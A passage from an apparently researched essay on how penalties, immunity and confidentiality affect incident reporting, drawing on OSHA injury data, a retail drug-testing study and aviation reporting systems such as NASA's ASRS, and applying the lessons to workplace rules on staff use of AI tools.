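Fines also give employers a reason to hide injuries. Researchers at Washington State University distinguish employers who fail to report injuries to the authorities from workers who fail to report them to their employers. Both kinds of underreporting matter to OSHA, which uses employers' own injury counts to choose inspection targets, so a firm that leaves injuries off its log looks safer than it is. In November 2026, the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety reported in *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) that the Labor Department's inspector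 general had again pointed to missing employer injury data.

### Penalties and prizes for the worker

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. The refinery had tied workers' bonuses to low rates of injury and illness, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. GAO opened its 2012 report with this case. The bonuses didn't necessarily contribute to the explosion, but when workers are afraid to report hazards, managers lose one of their main ways of learning about them.

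GAO distinguished two kinds of bonus scheme. Rate-based schemes reward workers for having few reported injuries, for instance with $100 each after a year without one. Behaviour-based schemes reward actions such as pointing out a hazard. From a representative survey of US manufacturers, it estimated that 22% had rate-based schemes in 2010 and 14% had behaviour-based ones. Discipline was much more common. Almost 70% had demerit systems, which penalize unsafe acts, and 56% tested workers for drugs or alcohol after an incident.

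Outside pressure may explain some of the rate-based schemes. Companies sometimes ask a manufacturer for its injury rate before giving it a contract. Of the manufacturers that had received such a request, 38% had a rate-based scheme, compared with 13% of the others. A penalty aimed at the firm, such as a lost contract, can thus give workers a reason not to report injuries.

GAO found little research on whether these schemes suppress reports. Of the six studies of bonuses it reviewed, only two examined reporting, and neither found an effect. Both relied on workers' perceptions of their workplaces, and one covered only nurses in two states. Several of the more than 50 experts and officials GAO interviewed still believed that rate-based schemes discourage reporting, especially when a whole team loses its reward because one member is injured. Some said researchers could not settle the question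 without access to medical records, which would show injuries that workers had hidden from their employers.

Fear of discipline for reporting an injury or illness seems to be widespread among workers. Drug Policy Facts' *Post-Accident Drug Testing As A Disincentive to Accident Reporting* quotes a US government report in which 67% of occupational health practitioners said they had seen this fear in workers. Only 46% thought it had at least a minor effect on the accuracy of employers' records. These answers don't establish how many injuries go unreported because of it.

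### The measurement trap

A company that introduces a penalty and then sees fewer reported injuries may have become safer, or its workers may have stopped reporting. Suppose a factory has 100 injuries a year, 20 of them severe and 80 minor. Nobody can hide a severe injury, but workers report only 60 of the minor ones, so the factory records 80. The table shows three things that could happen the following year.

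| | Severe injuries | Minor injuries | Minor injuries reported | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 20 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Work becomes safer | 15 | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| Workers hide more | 20 | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Work becomes slightly safer and workers report everything | 18 | 72 | 72 | 90 |

Reported injuries fall by a quarter in both the second and third rows, so a manager who looks only at the total can't tell a real improvement from a cover-up. In the last row, the factory has become safer but its record looks worse than before, so a manager whose bonus depends on the total would prefer the cover-up.

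Severe injuries can be used to tell safer work from more hiding, because they fall when work becomes safer but stay the same when workers hide more. In the third row, where workers hide more, severe injuries therefore rise from 25% to 33% of all reports. Researchers use this difference by comparing injuries that people can hide with injuries that they can't. The comparison needs a lot of data, because a fall from 20 severe injuries to 15 at one factory could easily be chance. It can also mislead if a safety measure prevents minor injuries better than severe ones.

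National statistics have the same problem. ISHN's *Labor Secretary* (2010) reported that the official US rate of workplace injuries and illnesses had fallen from 3.9 to 3.6 per 100 full-time workers in 2009, and that the Labor Secretary was concerned about "the widespread existence of programs that discourage workers from reporting injuries". Part of the fall may have been real, but we can't tell how much from the total rate alone.

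The California study does well on a rough version of this test. Injuries fell by 9% but compensation costs fell by 26%, so the average cost per injury fell by almost a fifth. If workers had merely stopped reporting minor injuries, that average would have risen. The cost figure probably depends heavily on a few very expensive claims, but it points towards real prevention.

A statistical alternative is to model an accident and its report as separate events, estimating together how likely the accident is to happen and how likely someone is to report it. Jablonowski and Tolle used this method, which they call detection-controlled regression, in *The Impacts of Supervisor Attributes and Supervision-Related Policies on Safety and Environmental Outcomes*. The results depend on the assumptions that separate the two probabilities, so the method works best as a supplement to data on injuries that nobody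 can hide.

### Drug tests after accidents

The most careful study of a penalty linked to reporting is *Does Post-Accident Drug Testing Reduce Injuries?* (Morantz and Mas, 2008), which examined a new rule at a large US retail chain. The company was already testing job applicants and workers whom managers suspected of using drugs. The rule also required anyone who reported a work injury needing medical attention to take a drug test immediately. A supervisor watched the worker take a cheek swab, and in practice a positive result always led to dismissal.

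The chain introduced the rule in 17 districts at different times between late 2004 and early 2006. Morantz and Mas compared these with 27 districts that did not have it, using about 62,000 claims and reports from 2002 to 2007. Workers' compensation claims fell by about 12% after adjusting for hours worked and lasting differences between districts. They then simulated assigning the rule to random districts and dates a thousand times, and fewer than 1% of the simulations showed a fall as large.

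The drop was larger for injuries that were easier to hide. Reports of injuries that needed only first aid fell by 18%. Claims that involved medical bills but no lost work fell by about 14%. For sudden injuries that kept people off work, the estimated fall was 6%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The strongest evidence that workers hid injuries comes from those that develop gradually, such as carpal tunnel syndrome. Other people can't easily tell when such an injury began or whether work caused it. Claims for gradual injuries fell by about 35%, compared with 13% for sudden ones, even though the company had formally exempted gradual injuries from testing. Many workers may not have known about the exemption, and the company had told supervisors to test when in doubt. Workers apparently responded to what they feared would happen rather than to the written policy.

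The results for cuts were more mixed. Morantz and Mas expected cuts to be hard to hide because they bleed. As expected, first-aid reports for cuts rose by about 19% while those for other injuries fell by about 27%. But among claims with medical bills and no lost work, cuts fell slightly more than other injuries. Morantz and Mas described their evidence of under-reporting as circumstantial, since drug users might have become more careful in ways that mainly prevented minor injuries. They also considered whether workers were delaying reports until they could pass a drug test, but workers reported injuries faster after the change, perhaps because it reminded them of an old rule requiring immediate reports.

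That old rule threatened anyone who failed to report an injury with discipline, up to dismissal. Drug users now risked their jobs by reporting an injury as well as by hiding one. Full-time workers, who had the most to lose, changed their behaviour far more than part-timers. People did respond to the penalty, but much of its effect seems to have been to discourage reporting. Even workers who used no drugs had some reason to avoid the test, since they might find it intrusive or fear a false positive.

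Morantz and Mas point out that random testing would have avoided this problem, because a worker can't escape a random test by staying silent about an injury. The company could have tested for drugs without making an injury report the trigger.

### Enforcement that goes with more reporting

None of this means that employers should stop enforcing safety rules. *Accident under-reporting among employees* (Probst and Estrada, 2010) found more unreported accidents where supervisors enforced safety rules inconsistently. If discipline in general silenced people, we would expect more under-reporting where supervisors were strict. *Organizational Safety Climate and Supervisor Safety Enforcement* (Probst, 2015) followed up with 1,238 employees in 33 organizations. Supervisors' enforcement again predicted how much employees under-reported, but it mattered less in organizations with a good safety climate,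 where employees believed their employer took safety seriously.

Consistent enforcement might encourage reporting because workers can predict what will happen to them. If a supervisor ignores missing goggles for months and then disciplines someone who gets a splinter in the eye, workers learn that reporting an injury gets them punished. They have less reason to hide an injury if the supervisor objects to missing goggles every time. These are survey results, however, and enforcement may not be the cause. Good supervisors may both enforce rules and earn their workers' trust, and workers may report because of the trust.

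GAO's review supports a broader version of the same idea, concluding that how an employer manages safety influences workers more than any single scheme. Of 21 studies of safety culture, 16 found that a good safety culture improved safe behaviour, injury rates or reporting. Only four studied reporting of injuries or accidents, and three of those found that a good culture made reporting more likely. All four had limitations, and most did not use random samples.

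### The rule against punishing reports

US law tries to distinguish punishing a worker for an unsafe act from punishing a worker for reporting an injury. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 prohibited employers from retaliating against workers who reported injuries, but a worker had to complain to OSHA within 30 days. Safety+Health's *OSHA needs to improve incentive program policies, GAO says* describes a March 2012 memo that OSHA sent its managers about policies that penalize reporting. In 2016, OSHA added a direct prohibition on this retaliation to its recordkeeping regulations, at 29 CFR 1904.35.

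Under the 2016 rule, employers must have a reasonable procedure for reporting injuries, and a procedure is not reasonable if it would discourage a reasonable employee from reporting accurately. Employers must tell employees of their right to report, and may not fire or otherwise discriminate against them for doing so. The rule also allowed OSHA to cite an employer even if no worker had complained in time. OSHA began enforcing these provisions in December 2016.

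Employers may still discipline a worker who broke a safety rule and was hurt as a result. In its guidance, OSHA asked whether the employer also disciplined people who broke the same rule without getting hurt. If not, the employer was probably punishing the worker for reporting the injury and using the broken rule as an excuse. This test is practical because an employer's disciplinary records should show whether anyone was ever warned before an accident.

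OSHA was at first suspicious of blanket drug testing after injuries and of prizes for low injury rates. In October 2018, under a new administration, it issued a more permissive memo. Employers could keep rate-based prizes if they took precautions against discouraging reports, such as by also rewarding workers who identified hazards. They could test for drugs to find the cause of an incident if they tested everyone whose conduct might have contributed, not just those who reported injuries. The text of the rule did not change, but the memo made enforcement against these practices less likely.

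The 2016 text seems to have remained in place through the deregulation of 2025. Safety+Health's *In deregulation push, OSHA publishes one final rule and 25 proposed rules* lists recordkeeping proposals about COVID-19 in health care and a column for musculoskeletal disorders, neither of which concerns retaliation. According to J. J. Keller, OSHA's 2026 agenda also includes a final rule on how the agency handles retaliation complaints under whistleblower laws.

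A legal right to report doesn't stop an employer from retaliating. *OSHA Finds Railroad Retaliated Over Lightning Concerns* (Occupational Health & Safety, October 2026) reported that OSHA had ordered the railroad Union Pacific to pay at least $304,869 for firing a worker who raised concerns about working in storms. The case arose under a separate railroad safety law, and Union Pacific is challenging the order. A worker deciding whether to speak up has to consider that they could lose their job now and perhaps win compensation later.

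### What this means for AI rules

The person who breaks an AI rule often doesn't control the conditions that made breaking it attractive. An analyst can't buy a company licence for a secure chatbot, and a programmer may not be able to set up an isolated machine on which an agent can do no damage, but their managers can. The evidence on fines supports penalising whoever can remove the hazard, which in AI use will often be the employer or the manager who set the deadline and provided no approved tool. Staff who can't change those conditions are more likely to respond to a penalty by hiding what they do.

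Penalizing department heads for every AI incident gives them a reason to discourage reports, just as bonuses for low injury rates can. A company would do better to hold them responsible for things it can check independently, such as whether their staff have an approved tool and know the rules.

The retail study is also relevant to security investigations. Suppose a programmer reports that an agent deleted the wrong folder, and the company responds by searching six months of the programmer's activity for other violations. Colleagues will learn that a report triggers a search, just as the retail workers learned that an injury triggered a drug test. Even people who have broken no rules may then prefer to fix a similar mistake quietly. Random audits can find the same violations without tying searches to reports. The hidden phrases at ICML similarly caught reviewers without anyone having to confess.

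An employer that tolerates chatbot use until something goes wrong, and then enforces its ban, is in effect punishing the employee for reporting the problem or for having bad luck. OSHA's test applies directly to an account manager who admits pasting a contract into a chatbot. If the employer has never warned anyone else for the same thing, the admission is probably the real reason for the punishment.

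Two differences suggest that staff will hide AI incidents more than they hide injuries. Injured workers often want treatment and compensation, which gives them some reason to report, but someone who catches an AI mistake in time usually gains nothing by reporting it. Severe AI incidents are also easier to hide than severe injuries because unsanctioned use leaves few records. If AI reports fall after a company announces penalties, the company can compare them with events that outsiders notice, such as client complaints, but it will still miss some serious cases.

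## Immunity and confidentiality: evidence from aviation

The retail chain in the drug-testing study treated an injury report as a reason to investigate whoever made it. US aviation has done nearly the opposite for fifty years. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it promptly can avoid the penalty, and the people who read the report don't tell the regulator who sent it. NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* puts the total so far at over 2 million reports.

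The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates pilots and can fine them and suspend the certificates they need to fly. The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but NASA runs it. NASA does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots.

### What happens to a report

Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, described the process as the system's director, and Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, a law review article, adds detail about the early years. It has five steps:

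1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else in aviation fills in a form. The person's name and contact details go on a detachable strip.
2. A NASA reviewer, such as a lawyer with aviation experience, reads the form. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department with the name attached. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it, also with the name, to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes.
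3. An analyst with experience of flying or air traffic control studies the report and telephones the sender if something is unclear. In the late 1970s analysts wanted to call about 16% of reporters and reached about 70% of those.
4. The analyst removes the strip, mails it back with a date stamp, and deletes the names of people and companies from the text. NASA's early goal was to finish this within 72 hours.
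5. The text goes into a database. If it describes an urgent hazard, the staff also send an alert to the FAA or to whoever else can fix it.

Until NASA returns the identification strip, it knows who sent the report and keeps that confidential. Afterwards, the report is anonymous even to NASA. Analysts can therefore ask questions before returning the strip, but they keep no list of names that someone could leak or a court could demand. Reporters seem to trust this. In the first three months, about 99% of them gave enough detail for an analyst to contact them, according to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976). AOPA, a pilots' association, says in *Safety through confidentiality* that NASA has never exposed a reporter's identity.

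### What the waiver covers

Reynard distinguished two kinds of immunity. Use immunity means that the FAA can't use a report, or anything it learns from the report, to punish someone. Transactional immunity means that the FAA will not punish anyone for the reported event, even if it learns about the event in another way. Suppose a pilot flies at the wrong altitude and reports it to NASA, and the FAA sees the same mistake on radar. The FAA could still suspend the pilot based on the radar record if the pilot had only use immunity, but not if the pilot had transactional immunity.

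ASRS offers both, but the transactional kind, which the FAA calls a waiver of disciplinary action, has conditions. The FAA circular that Reynard quoted imposes no fine or suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
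- the person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days.

The returned strip is the proof. The FAA may still record a violation, and that record makes the pilot ineligible for the waiver for the next five years. The waiver binds only the FAA, so an airline can still discipline its own pilot.

These conditions would exclude much unsanctioned AI use. A pilot usually drifts off altitude by accident, but a programmer who installs a forbidden agent usually does so knowingly. An employer that copied the aviation rule exactly would protect a programmer who let an approved agent delete the wrong folder, but not one who did the same with a forbidden agent, even though the second has more reason to keep quiet. The theory of just culture must settle which deliberate breaches an employer should forgive. The aviation record can't show that forgiving them works, because the FAA has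 mostly refused to do so.

### Immunity for near-collisions, 1968 to 1971

The FAA first tried immunity with near-collisions in the air. In a 1969 circular to pilots, *Near Midair Collision Reporting*, the agency explained that many incidents went unreported before 1968 because the people involved feared enforcement. From January 1968 it promised not to act against anyone involved in a reported near-collision, even if its own investigation revealed a violation. The FAA received these reports itself.

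The promise of immunity lapsed on 31 December 1971, as FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) confirms. According to Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), a blog post that reproduces the FAA's own chronology, the agency saw no need to continue because later data had matched the findings from 1968. The FAA had offered immunity to gather a research sample and ended it once it had the sample.

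Eisenbraun, relying on testimony to Congress, wrote that after immunity ended the number of reports fell so far that the results became useless. According to the same testimony, immunity lasted about one year, but the FAA's circulars show that it lasted four, so the witnesses did not remember the sequence perfectly. The few surviving counts also suggest a fall. *A Statistical Evaluation of Aircraft Collision-Hazard Warning System Techniques* (1970) estimates that people were reporting more than 2,000 near-collisions a year while immunity was in force. A federal table, *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*, lists 568 for 1980. By then, though, pilots could report to NASA instead, and the two figures may not count the same events. Reports probably fell by a large amount, but any estimate of how much would be a guess.

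Britain declined to run the same experiment. In May 1971 a member of parliament, Norman Tebbit, asked for a trial period in which people who reported near-collisions would not be disciplined. According to Hansard (1971), the official record of debates, the minister replied that there was no evidence that the possibility of discipline deterred pilots. Tebbit answered that air traffic controllers had told him it deterred them. The minister's reasoning was flawed, because people who are too afraid to report do not appear in a file of reports. An executive who sees no AI incidents in the log and concludes that staff feel free to report them would make the same mistake.

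### The regulator's own program, and NASA's

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and survived. The pilots reported it to United's new internal reporting program, and United warned its other pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper making the case for confidential reporting, states that no method then existed to share the warning with other airlines. However, Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, told AOPA that United had informed the FAA, which "didn't know what to do with the information".

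In April 1975 the FAA announced a general reporting program that promised immunity for prompt reports, except those involving reckless operation, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, a crime or an accident. The Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union, was sceptical and wanted a third party to handle the reports. Connell recalled that the FAA received no reports in six months. A witness told Congress in 1979 that the volume of reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, which implies that the FAA had received a few. Either way, immunity alone persuaded few pilots to report.

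The near-collision program had also sent reports to the FAA, yet it attracted plenty of them. Pilots probably trusted the FAA's promise of immunity much less in 1975 than they had in 1968, although its wording was similar. By then, Eisenbraun recorded, aviation groups widely believed that the FAA had manipulated or withheld the near-collision data. The agency had also shown that it could withdraw immunity once it had learned enough.

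The FAA then asked NASA to receive the reports as a neutral party, and ASRS opened on 15 April 1976. The exceptions to the waiver stayed the same. NASA received 1,464 reports in the first three months, 62% of them from pilots and other aircrew and 34% from controllers. By 1979 it was receiving more than 5,000 a year, compared with the 2,000 its designers had expected.

The contrast between 1975 and 1976 is the best evidence that who receives the reports matters separately from the penalty. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the FAA had also persuaded the pilots' and controllers' organizations to recommend the new system to their members and had agreed to keep the names of airlines and aircraft models out of the data. But the organizations gave their support largely because NASA would hold the reports. An employer can't easily reproduce that independence inside one company, where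 the security team that receives AI reports often also enforces the rules.

### The dispute of 1979

In March 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed to end the waiver. NASA would continue to receive reports and remove names, and the FAA still couldn't use a report as evidence. But if the FAA learned about a violation from another source, it could punish the person even if they had reported it. In Reynard's terms, Bond wanted to keep use immunity and end transactional immunity.

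Bond argued that the waiver was damaging enforcement. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but could not pursue another 116, about a quarter of the total, because of immunity. Actions against airlines and their staff had also fallen by 22% while traffic grew. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond accepted that people have a right not to incriminate themselves, but thought the system had become a way to escape accountability, even for violations that other people had seen.

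The original rules were generous. One person's report protected everyone involved in the incident. If the FAA did not ask NASA within 45 days whether a report existed, the waiver applied anyway.

John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, examined the 116 cases. About 28% had collapsed because the FAA had not queried NASA within the 45 days. In another 40%, the FAA's own inspectors had described faulty FAA equipment or procedures. Subtracting both groups leaves about 37 cases, or 8% of the total, in which immunity alone seems to have saved a pilot from a deserved penalty. Those cases are still a real drawback of immunity, and some pilots in the cases involving faulty equipment or procedures may also have been careless.

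Supporters of the system also argued that only about 3% of the reports concerned enforcement at all. This figure seems to come from a check of the FAA's queries in 1978, in which NASA's staff found 175 that matched a report. About 5,500 reports arrived each year at the time. If so, the figure counts only incidents that the FAA was already pursuing and leaves out violations it never heard of. There were probably many of these, because about 70% of reports described human error. Connell told AOPA much later that about 42% of reports had nothing to do with infractions, which suggests that more than half did.

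The two sides' figures therefore don't contradict each other. Bond measured the share of the FAA's cases that immunity had stopped, and the supporters measured the share of NASA's reports that had stopped a case. A waiver can stop a quarter of an enforcement office's cases even if nearly all the reports stop none. The important question is whether the reports are worth the lost cases, and Bond's argument on that point was weaker. Bond told Congress that the FAA's regional directors unanimously thought ASRS had produced nothing significant they didn't already know. The system's advisory committee, whose members came mainly from outside the FAA, found the opposite.

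The proposal also met with distrust. John O'Donnell, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, warned that nobody would provide detailed information if the FAA could then "build a case" with it, although Bond's plan did not allow that. Burton had already asked Bond whether the FAA could assume that an average pilot would understand the distinction. Workers in the drug-testing study likewise seem to have overlooked an exemption that protected them. An employer that keeps part of a promise and withdraws the rest should expect many staff to notice only the withdrawal.

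Bond gave way, and the FAA and the advisory committee settled on a compromise, which took effect on 1 July 1979. It limited the waiver to the person who reported, required them to prove they had filed in time, and excluded anyone the FAA had already found in violation. The FAA could also finish its investigations and record its findings. In exchange, the bar on using reports as evidence, previously a promise in a circular, became a formal regulation. Reynard thought no regulator would have tolerated the looser waiver for long, so keeping it would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system.

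### Report volume after the compromise

If full immunity had been essential, the number of reports should have fallen after 1979. Over the long run it rose enormously.

| Period | Protection from penalties | Who received reports | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 to 1971 | Everyone involved in a near-collision | FAA | Over 2,000 a year (estimate) |
| 1975 | Everyone involved, with exceptions | FAA | Close to none |
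| 1976 to 1979 | Everyone involved, with exceptions | NASA | Over 5,000 a year |
| 1997 | Only the reporter, with more conditions | NASA | About 32,000 a year |
| 2017 | Same | NASA | 94,302 |
| 2022 | Same | NASA | About 66,000 |

The 1997 figure comes from *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), the 2017 figure from AOPA, and the 2022 figure from monthly averages in *Whether Report?*, an article by Norman, an airline pilot and researcher. NASA's website mentions "hundreds of thousands" of reports a year, but none of these counts supports that. Lighter traffic after the pandemic may partly explain the fall between 2017 and 2022.

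The growth in reports exaggerates the rise in candour. Since 1979 each person involved in an incident has needed their own report to get the waiver, so one incident can produce several, and many airlines now forward reports from their internal programs to NASA. The figures also wouldn't show a dip in the months after July 1979. Still, narrowing the waiver didn't destroy the system. For employers, this suggests that immunity need not be total, provided that staff trust whoever receives their reports and know the exceptions in advance.

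The rise also hides large differences between occupations. After adjusting for the size of each group, Norman estimated that controllers under-report by about 50%, dispatchers by about 32% and maintenance staff by about 96%, apparently in comparison with pilots. NASA offers all of them the same confidentiality, so that can't explain the gap. Norman's survey of about 400 aviation workers, followed by interviews, found that mechanics and controllers often saw their reporting programs as punitive. In heavy maintenance, 30 or more technicians may work on an aircraft, but the one person who signs off takes the blame. Survey participation was voluntary, so the results can't show how common these views are, but fear of punishment is a consistent explanation because the FAA's waiver doesn't stop employers from punishing staff.

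### Denmark and the Netherlands

In the two best-known European cases, by contrast, reporting fell sharply after people lost protection. *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official of Denmark's aviation authority, describes how a freedom of information law forced the authority to reveal the contents of occurrence reports in 1997. Airlines complained, and the country's accident investigators stopped giving the authority supplementary information. In 1998 there were half as many reports as in 1996.

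Parliament responded in 2001 by unanimously changing the law. Reporting became compulsory and confidential, and officials who disclosed reports would break the law. The authorities could no longer prosecute people on the basis of their own reports. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System* (2003), an international conference paper, lists 3,617 reports for 2002 and an increase of more than 75% in reports about flight operations. Christensen's later average of about 3,700 a year is consistent with the total of 20,722 by March 2007.

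The fall in Danish reports after 1997 is good evidence for confidentiality, since exposure was what changed. The rise after 2001 is harder to interpret, although advocates sometimes present the Danish figures as proof that protection makes people report. The new law also made it illegal not to report, and it brought in reports from air traffic control, about a quarter of the 2002 total, that the authority had not received before. The rise also started from a low base. If flight reports had stayed at half their 1996 level until the new law, a 75% rise would have brought them back to only about seven-eighths of that level, so Denmark may mainly have recovered reports it had lost.

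In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers, and the court found them "not to be devoid of blame" but did not punish them. Julian Moxon reported in Flight International that controllers then filed 50% fewer reports, and quoted the head of the Dutch air traffic service as saying the service was still suffering. Moxon gave no underlying counts, and both the service's head and Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, were arguing for legal protection at the time.

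Even so, the fall is strikingly large given that nobody received a penalty. In Becker's terms, *L* was zero in the only case controllers had seen, unless the investigation and trial count as the loss, which they evidently do.

### Why reporting rose when one organization dropped punishment

The American and Danish reforms each changed several things at once, so they can't show why people began to report. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, and Tom Laursen, an air traffic controller, asked people directly. They followed an unnamed organization with 1,400 employees, including 400 front-line operators, for two years and described the results in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare, 2007).

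At first, operators reported incidents to their line managers, who reprimanded or retrained them. About six months into the study, the organization let them report instead to a safety staff of fellow operators. Only the safety staff could connect a report with a person. They interviewed the reporter, looked for causes beyond the individual's mistake, and let the reporter comment on the draft before anyone else saw it.

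Reports increased in both number and quality. Even under the old, punitive system, operators had been quick to confess, because a colleague would probably have reported them otherwise and a prompt apology ended the matter. But they left out the explanation, so punishment had produced reports that were useless for learning. One operator admitted to not having told the truth about an incident, and said that the line manager had encouraged this by assuming a single cause.

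When Dekker and Laursen asked why people were now more willing to report, the main answer was that they could "make a difference", not that nobody would punish them. This matters for employers who think a promise of immunity is enough. An account manager who admits to pasting a contract into a chatbot has a reason to report the next problem if the company responds by buying a secure tool for summaries, but not if it only promises that nothing will happen to them.

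The study is limited because it covered one organization, relied on interviews and published no report counts. Laursen had introduced a confidential reporting system professionally, so the researchers may have been inclined to like what they saw. People may also prefer to say they report out of public spirit rather than because they feel safe. The lack of punishment could have been necessary even though it did not motivate them. But Norman's findings agree with the study's. All four groups in Norman's study said a lack of feedback strongly discouraged them from reporting, and the analysis suggests that this frustration largely fades where staff believe their organization treats people fairly.

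ASRS seems to have understood early that people need a reason to keep reporting. It returns each reporter's identification strip with a letter of thanks, new forms and the latest issue of *Callback*, a newsletter of lessons from other people's reports. Reynard warned that most people would stop reporting if they no longer saw value in it.

### Company programs and compulsory reporting

Airlines also run their own reporting schemes under the Aviation Safety Action Program, which the FAA set up in 1997. Staff report to a group made up of the airline, the FAA and usually the union. The group responds with corrective action, such as training, instead of discipline. According to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021), 262 operators ran 767 such programs for pilots, mechanics, cabin crew and others. The FAA has a similar arrangement for its controllers. It also waives enforcement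 against companies that disclose their own inadvertent violations, but only if they come forward before the FAA finds out, stop the violation at once and prepare a lasting fix that includes a follow-up audit.

A company program can produce solutions suited to that company, but NASA's paper also lists weaknesses. Reporters may hold back because the company could face legal claims, managers may suppress findings that embarrass them, and, as with United's warning in 1974, other companies never learn from the reports unless somebody shares them. Some staff don't trust the process even when the regulator takes part. One controller told Norman that he or she reviewed the recordings of an event before reporting it, because the review group might never pass on what it found.

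Europe relies more on mandatory reporting. A 2003 EU directive required member states to have mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting, much like Denmark's. Regulation 376/2014 later replaced the directive. According to Aerossurance's *NASA ASRS at 40 and the Continued Challenge of Timeliness*, the US has no equivalent mandatory scheme, and ASRS partly fills that role. Mandatory reporting can produce more reports, but Reynard expected people to fill in the forms superficially, and the grudging confessions that Dekker and Laursen describe support his view.

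### From reports to repairs

Reports improve safety only if somebody acts on them. In the program's first three months, NASA sent out 130 alerts, and by mid-August 1976 it had received 108 replies. In 70 cases the recipients had taken action or planned to, though in 19 of these they had begun before the alert arrived. The rest included alerts with too little information and cases where investigators found no problem. One pilot reported that, on a night approach to Las Vegas, controllers had cleared the plane to descend to 3,500 feet over terrain where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report, and the FAA changed its procedures there after NASA passed on the pattern.

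More recently, pilots complained that mirrors at a solar power plant in the California desert were dazzling them. ASRS issued an alert, the operators eventually repositioned the mirrors, and the complaints declined. Cases like these show that reports can lead to repairs, but people cite them because they ended well. ASRS's remit largely excludes following up on every alert, and NASA does not issue formal recommendations and can't order anyone to act. By the time Connell retired, ASRS's funding had been flat since 1997 while the annual number of reports had about tripled, and only about 7% of reports reached the public database.

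Denmark offers a better test because its authority tracked a specific hazard. The reports showed that aircraft were often entering runways without permission, and in autumn 2002 the authority began a campaign to stop it. Analysis traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout. Recorded cases in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9. The initial rise may reflect greater awareness or the partial first year of the campaign. The other Danish totals don't suggest that pilots later stopped reporting, so much of the fall is probably real.

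The FAA's near-collision database of the 1980s shows how a regulator can fail to use reports it already has. In 1981 the government fired most of the country's air traffic controllers after a strike, and the FAA repeatedly cited a falling number of near-collision reports as a sign that flying was as safe as before. *Aviation Safety*, a report for Congress (Moore, 1987), describes how a consumer group, the Aviation Consumer Action Project, then obtained the raw reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found many that were missing from the database. FAA inspectors had to investigate a report before it was entered, and some reports were never investigated or never reached headquarters.

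The FAA corrected its count of near-collision reports from 286 to 475 for 1983 and from 299 to 589 for 1984. It had left out about 40% of the reports in the first year and half in the second. Reports had been rising steadily, not falling. Pilots had been filing them, so more immunity would not have helped. The FAA instead changed how it handled the reports. From January 1985, field offices had to send every preliminary report to one central point in Washington, which logged it on arrival, and inspectors had 90 days to investigate.

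Even a complete count of errors needs interpretation. According to AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses*, the FAA's recorded failures to keep aircraft safely apart rose from 1,895 in the year ending September 2011 to 4,394 in the year ending September 2012. The FAA attributed the rise to a new system that let staff report errors without fear of punishment and detected some errors automatically. Government auditors doubted that this fully explained the rise, because error rates had also increased at facilities where computers already counted errors. The automatic counts gave the auditors an independent check on voluntary reports.

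The most serious recent failure was the collision of an Army helicopter and a regional airliner near Reagan National Airport in Washington on 29 January 2025, which killed all 67 people on board the two aircraft. In March, the NTSB reported that airliners and helicopters had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Voluntary reports described the same conflicts. The helicopter route ran close beneath the path of aircraft landing on one of the runways, and the FAA closed that stretch only after the crash.

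Fifty years earlier, a warning had reached one airline but not another. By 2025 the regulator had the reports and tracking data in its own systems, but no one had used them to make a decision about the route. A company that sets up a protected channel for AI incidents could fail in the same way if the people who read the reports can't change the tools or the rules. The company needs someone with that authority who must answer each serious report by a fixed date, as the FAA's inspectors had to after 1985.

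## Just culture: which rule-breaking should be punished

The FAA waives penalties only for inadvertent violations, but most unsanctioned AI use is deliberate. An employer who wants staff to report it needs another way to decide which deliberate violations to forgive. Safety researchers have worked on this problem since the 1990s. They call their approach just culture: the organization punishes reckless or malicious acts but not honest mistakes, and staff know in advance where the line is.

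### How just culture differs from immunity

In *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), the psychologist James Reason described a just culture as an atmosphere of trust in which the organization encourages and even rewards people for providing safety information, and everyone knows which behaviour is unacceptable. He thought a no-blame culture was "neither feasible nor desirable" because a few unsafe acts, such as sabotage or working drunk, deserve punishment, and staff would lose respect for an employer that forgave everything.

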